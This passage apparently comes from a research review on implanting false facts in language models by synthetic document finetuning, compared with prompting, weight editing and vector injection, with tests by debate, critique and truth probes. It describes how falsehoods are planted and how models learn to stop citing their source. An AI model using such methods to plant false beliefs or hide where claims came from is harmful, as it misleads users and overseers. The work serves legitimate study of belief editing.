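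Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters on texts that each contained several facts. The models recalled the later facts less accurately, with a word-overlap score up to 56% lower. Putting the preceding text before the question almost restored the probability of the right answer, even though that text didn't contain the answer. Paraphrasing the whole text didn't help. When a fact always appears in the same context, the model apparently comes to depend on that context to recall it.

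### Instructions, critique and debate

The first robustness test used a system prompt that opened with "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced how often SDF models asserted the false facts, but greatly reduced how often prompted models did. One false fact was that Kansas voters had removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. The SDF model repeated the invented result of 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment.

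In the critique test, the model had to say what was wrong with a passage that agreed with the false story. SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless it was egregious. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when critiquing a passage about it. Testing a belief with only one kind of question can therefore overstate how deep it is.

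In the four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions. SDF models mostly kept their claims and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often conceded. However, the printed debates about Kansas are a fairly weak test, because Claude mainly objected that such a narrow win couldn't have had legal effects so quickly, and never gave the real result.

Documents weakened belief in implanted facts more than arguments did. When Slocum and colleagues showed SDF models a simulated web search that returned the true story, the models' belief in the false story fell substantially. But a search that returned the false story also persuaded the unedited model, to a comparable degree for most classes of fact. A convincing document can therefore weaken belief in an implanted fact much as it can weaken belief in a true one.

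Longer reasoning had almost no effect. In Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in six implanted facts, including the one about cakes. One response included 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer. Gao and colleagues had found that reasoning undid most AlphaEdit edits in the same model. The two studies used different facts and questions, but the contrast suggests that a weight change can survive reasoning if the training behind it is broad enough.

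Plausibility predicts SDF's success fairly well. The probability that the unedited model assigns to the false answer accounts for about 60% of the variation on most measures of success. The facts from after the cutoff are weaker evidence than they seem, because the unedited model often assigns a higher probability to the false version. The real events were surprising, so a story in which they never happened can seem more likely. The list of false facts includes an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened, so the list may give the true version of that event by mistake.

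### Should a prompted model hold its ground?

A prompted model may be right to abandon the false claim when challenged. The persuasive prompt conflicts with what else the model has learned, so a sensible reader would set it aside if a later instruction said to answer from first principles. An SDF model has no such text to set aside, and what it "actually believes", in the words of the instruction, now includes the false claim. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can tell where a claim came from.

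Other results support the view that prompted models only act as if a false claim were true. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false story was true. It kept to the story well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, it gave up subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff more readily than SDF models did. An owner who wants a correction to persist would therefore prefer SDF, unless it matters more that the model can abandon a bad instruction.

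A post about the group's earlier work on SDF, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, goes further and argues that stating a fact in the system prompt doesn't create the kind of belief that matters. On this view, a test of belief gives a false positive if a prompted model scores highly on it. The three generality tests therefore fail, because prompted models pass them. The argument assumes that prompting can't create belief, but it does identify which tests distinguish SDF from prompting. These are mainly the robustness tests, in which a prompted model has good reason to change its answer.

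### Probes for truth

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief in the hidden states. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects such as companies and plants. The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true from the hidden state at the statement's last token, in layer 35 of the edited Llama. They applied it to pairs of answers, such as 350°F and 450°F. An edit counts as a success only if the probe classifies the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. Guessing at random on each answer separately would succeed a quarter of the time.

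Prompting and SDF both scored highly on the probe, except on the most egregious facts. Because prompting scored highly too, the probe may measure which answer fits the conversation as much as what the model has stored. Telling the model that it had learned something false lowered the score for prompting more than the score for SDF.

*What happens when you train models on false facts* found that SDF made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe in general, so some of the probe's errors could come from this blurring instead of a new belief. But blurring alone should push the score towards a quarter, so it wouldn't explain a high score.

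Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B by SDF, and included 20 other facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents.

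The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about events before it. A model has no stored knowledge that contradicts a claim about events after its cutoff, so a probe has little to detect. The three earlier events are better evidence that SDF can make a falsehood look like genuine knowledge.

The probe may flag an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The probe's direction partly matched features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but it also matched features for things that are normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on this difference. Asking an SDF model whether it had any surprising beliefs also often revealed the implanted fact.

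### Was the test fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit replaces one value with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. It can't directly store a story, so Slocum and colleagues split each one into single claims and had Claude rewrite each claim as a subject, an old value and a new value. Many claims didn't fit this format. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, year and topic would identify it, but AlphaEdit stores the new value under the hidden state at the subject's last token, which also reflects the words before it. The edit then applies to the whole phrase more than to the subject. Using several rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help.

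The setup may have put AlphaEdit at a further disadvantage. A story yields many edits about the same subject, which can overwrite one another. The appendix describes editing a single layer, whereas MEMIT, on which AlphaEdit builds, spreads each edit over several. The appendix also lists the MLP's up-projection as the edited matrix, although similar methods normally edit the matrix after it, so this may only be an error in the description. AlphaEdit's own tests used models of up to eight billion parameters, much smaller than this Llama.

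The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting stories, but not how well an edit to one simple fact withstands argument. A closer comparison would include editors designed for longer passages, such as UnKE and AnyEdit, which Zhou and colleagues discuss. Even those would use far less text than SDF, which uses 20 million tokens for each fact.

### One model that accepts any fact

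SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, mostly false, and put the matching fact in a tag before each document. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, was meant to make the model treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge.

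The main score, the belief rate, counts a response only if it relies on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. The original model scores near zero on the main tests because its responses almost always mention where the fact came from. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of training facts.

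The method fell between prompting and ordinary SDF. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, it came close to models trained on the particular fact, except for events after the cutoff, but in practical tasks it cited the prompt far more often than they did. When a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, it held out better than the original model did with a prompt, but not as well as ordinary SDF. Using a different model and only 10,000 documents per fact, this partly replicates the finding that SDF resists challenge best.

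Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. This raised several scores, but they acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. That alone could raise scores substantially. Without this training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

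They used a Jacobian lens to get evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Like the attribute lens, it approximates the upper layers with a linear map, but the map isn't specific to one relation. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the prompt-conditioned model did. The original model wouldn't assert the false fact itself, so they had it read text written by the trained model, which may have made the conflict more obvious.

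Ordinary SDF also made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, a side effect that the new method mostly avoided. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real. The score was the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect. Training on a single false fact lowered this score substantially, although scores on general exams hardly changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found another side effect, a bias towards the implanted topic in the hidden states. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how strongly the model believed the fact.

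### What this implies for injection

Slocum and colleagues did not test injection into a subject representation. They list the REMEDI paper among mechanistic editing methods, but AlphaEdit is the only such method they tested. Its failure is weak evidence about how REMEDI would perform, since REMEDI doesn't change the weights.

Injection would probably do worse than prompting on generality, because a question about a bakery's maintenance budget may never mention cakes. Robustness is harder to predict. An injected fact, like one from SDF, isn't stated in the prompt, so the model has no sentence there to disregard. The program would also add the vector again whenever "cake" appeared, including in an opponent's arguments and the model's own reasoning. But the weights would still link baking with 350°F, and the model could recover that figure from words such as "oven" or "sponge". The injected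 fact might therefore survive an instruction to distrust the model's training but not a debate that brings in related facts.

A direct test would use facts that every method can express, with one subject, one old value and one new value. It would give the same model each fact by prompt, injection, weight edit and SDF, and compare only the facts that all four methods had implanted successfully before any challenge. As a control, injecting ROME's vector without writing it into the weights would show whether making the change permanent affects its robustness. Injecting a random vector of the same length would show how much of any effect comes from disruption alone.

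Only some of the questions should name the subject. In some debates, the program should stop adding the vector before the last turn and recompute the earlier hidden states without it. If the model's last answer still supported 450°F, its earlier answers would be sustaining the claim. If injected facts withstood instructions and arguments as well as facts taught by SDF do, prompting is probably weaker because it puts the fact in a visible sentence, which a model can disregard. If the model abandoned injected facts as easily as prompted ones, SDF's strength would more likely come from its varied training.
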